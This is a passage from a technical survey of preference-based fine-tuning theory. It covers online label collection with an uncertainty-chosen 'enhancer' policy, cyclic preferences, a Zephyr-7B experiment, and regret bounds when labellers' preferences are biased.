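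Online collection can supply the comparisons that an offline dataset lacks. Like GSHF, Ye and colleagues' online algorithm collects labels on pairs drawn from a main policy and a second policy, the enhancer, chosen for its uncertainty. In their algorithm, the main policy is the equilibrium policy under the preferences estimated so far, and the enhancer is the policy whose win rate against it is most uncertain.

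In the example with two indistinguishable problems, the enhancer would soon answer C. Five comparisons of C with B would then be nearly enough to tell the problems apart, because C wins all five in problem 1 but has only about a one in a thousand chance of doing so in problem 2. In general, once even the enhancer's win rate is well estimated, so is every other rival's. The algorithm uses about $2d$ batches, where $d$ is a version of the eluder dimension for preference functions, and a total number of labels of order $d^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$. This bound contains no coverage coefficient. With that many labels, one of the main agent's policies is guaranteed to have a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm uses a validation set to pick a policy. Validation is harder than with a reward, since win rates against a few rivals cannot rule out a stronger rival.

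The main advantage of online collection therefore remains without the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it is larger in one respect, because the offline learner now needs better coverage. But the online learner has to seek out responses that might beat its current ones. If its policy gives only A and B, labels on its own responses will never provide information about C. Beating the previous policy also doesn't guarantee progress. In the opening cycle, a learner could move from A to C, then to B, then back to A, and win two thirds of comparisons with the previous policy at every step.

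Methods that save labels by inferring some preferences from others are also no longer justified. If A beats B and B beats C, a reward-based learner can often skip comparing A with C, but if the preferences form a cycle, it would wrongly infer that A beats C. With 1,000 unrelated responses, a reward model has 999 reward differences to estimate, while a general preference function has 499,500 probabilities. KL regularization still gives fast rates, with logarithmic regret online and $1/\varepsilon$ sample complexity offline, but these rates are not specific to online collection.

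Ye and colleagues tested a practical version on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model over three rounds. The enhancer's response was the winner of a tournament among four samples from the main agent, which favours quality rather than uncertainty. The online model beat offline IPO in 78% of comparisons, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 17.7%, compared with 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. However, the tournaments used several comparisons per prompt, while the offline methods had one. The experiment also lacked an online DPO baseline, so it does not show whether dropping the reward function helped.

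### Labellers who deviate from the truth

Labels can also fail to fit a reward function because labellers are biased. In the setting of Shi and colleagues, discussed with the regret bounds above, a true reward exists, but the preference probabilities of each of $M$ sources may deviate from the true ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over $T$ rounds. Regret is the total shortfall in true win probability against a fixed reference policy. The regret rate of $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$ is optimal in $T$, $M$ and $\omega$, but the upper and lower bounds depend differently on the dimension $d$. For linear rewards and known transitions, the upper bound is of order $d\sqrt{T/M}+d\omega$, while the bias term in the lower bound is only $\omega$.

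The lower bound for bias uses two responses, one of which beats the reference with probability $1/2+\omega/T$ while the other wins exactly half the time. Every source chooses its label by flipping a fair coin. Each label's probability is then off by at most $\omega/T$, so the sources stay within their budget, but the labels contain no information about which response is better, however many sources there are. Either response could be the better one, and in one of these two cases the learner picks the worse response at least half the time and has regret of at least $\omega/2$.

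The rate for the average gap per round has two parts, $1/\sqrt{MT}$ and $\omega/T$. The first depends only on the total number of labels $MT$, so four labels on each of 10,000 pairs count the same as one label on each of 40,000. The second is the average bias per label. If labellers are off by one percentage point in every comparison, no algorithm can guarantee an average gap below about half a point, however many labels it collects.

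Ignoring the bias can greatly increase regret. Shi and colleagues show that a standard optimistic learner that pools all the labels and allows only for random noise can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$. The learner's confidence set may exclude the true reward, and its optimism then leads it to keep choosing the wrong response. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons where the model was very uncertain, because a biased label would have the most influence there. The table gives the rates for $T=10{,}000$ and $M=4$, ignoring constants, dimension and logarithms.

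| Budget $\omega$ | Average bias per label | Lower bound | Weighted algorithm | Pooled labels, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 50 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 10,000 |

Raising the number of sources to 100 would reduce the weighted algorithm's rate from 60 to 20 in the first row, but only from 1,050 to 1,010 in the last. Adding sources helps little once $M$ exceeds about $T/\omega^2$.

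The algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance. Setting it to $\sqrt{T/M}$ preserves the statistical rate if the true budget is no larger than that, but gives no useful guarantee if the true budget is larger. With the three groups of labellers in the opening example, the total deviation would exceed any such limit. Every reward function is off by at least 1/6 on one of the three pairs, so the deviation keeps growing for as long as people label that pair.
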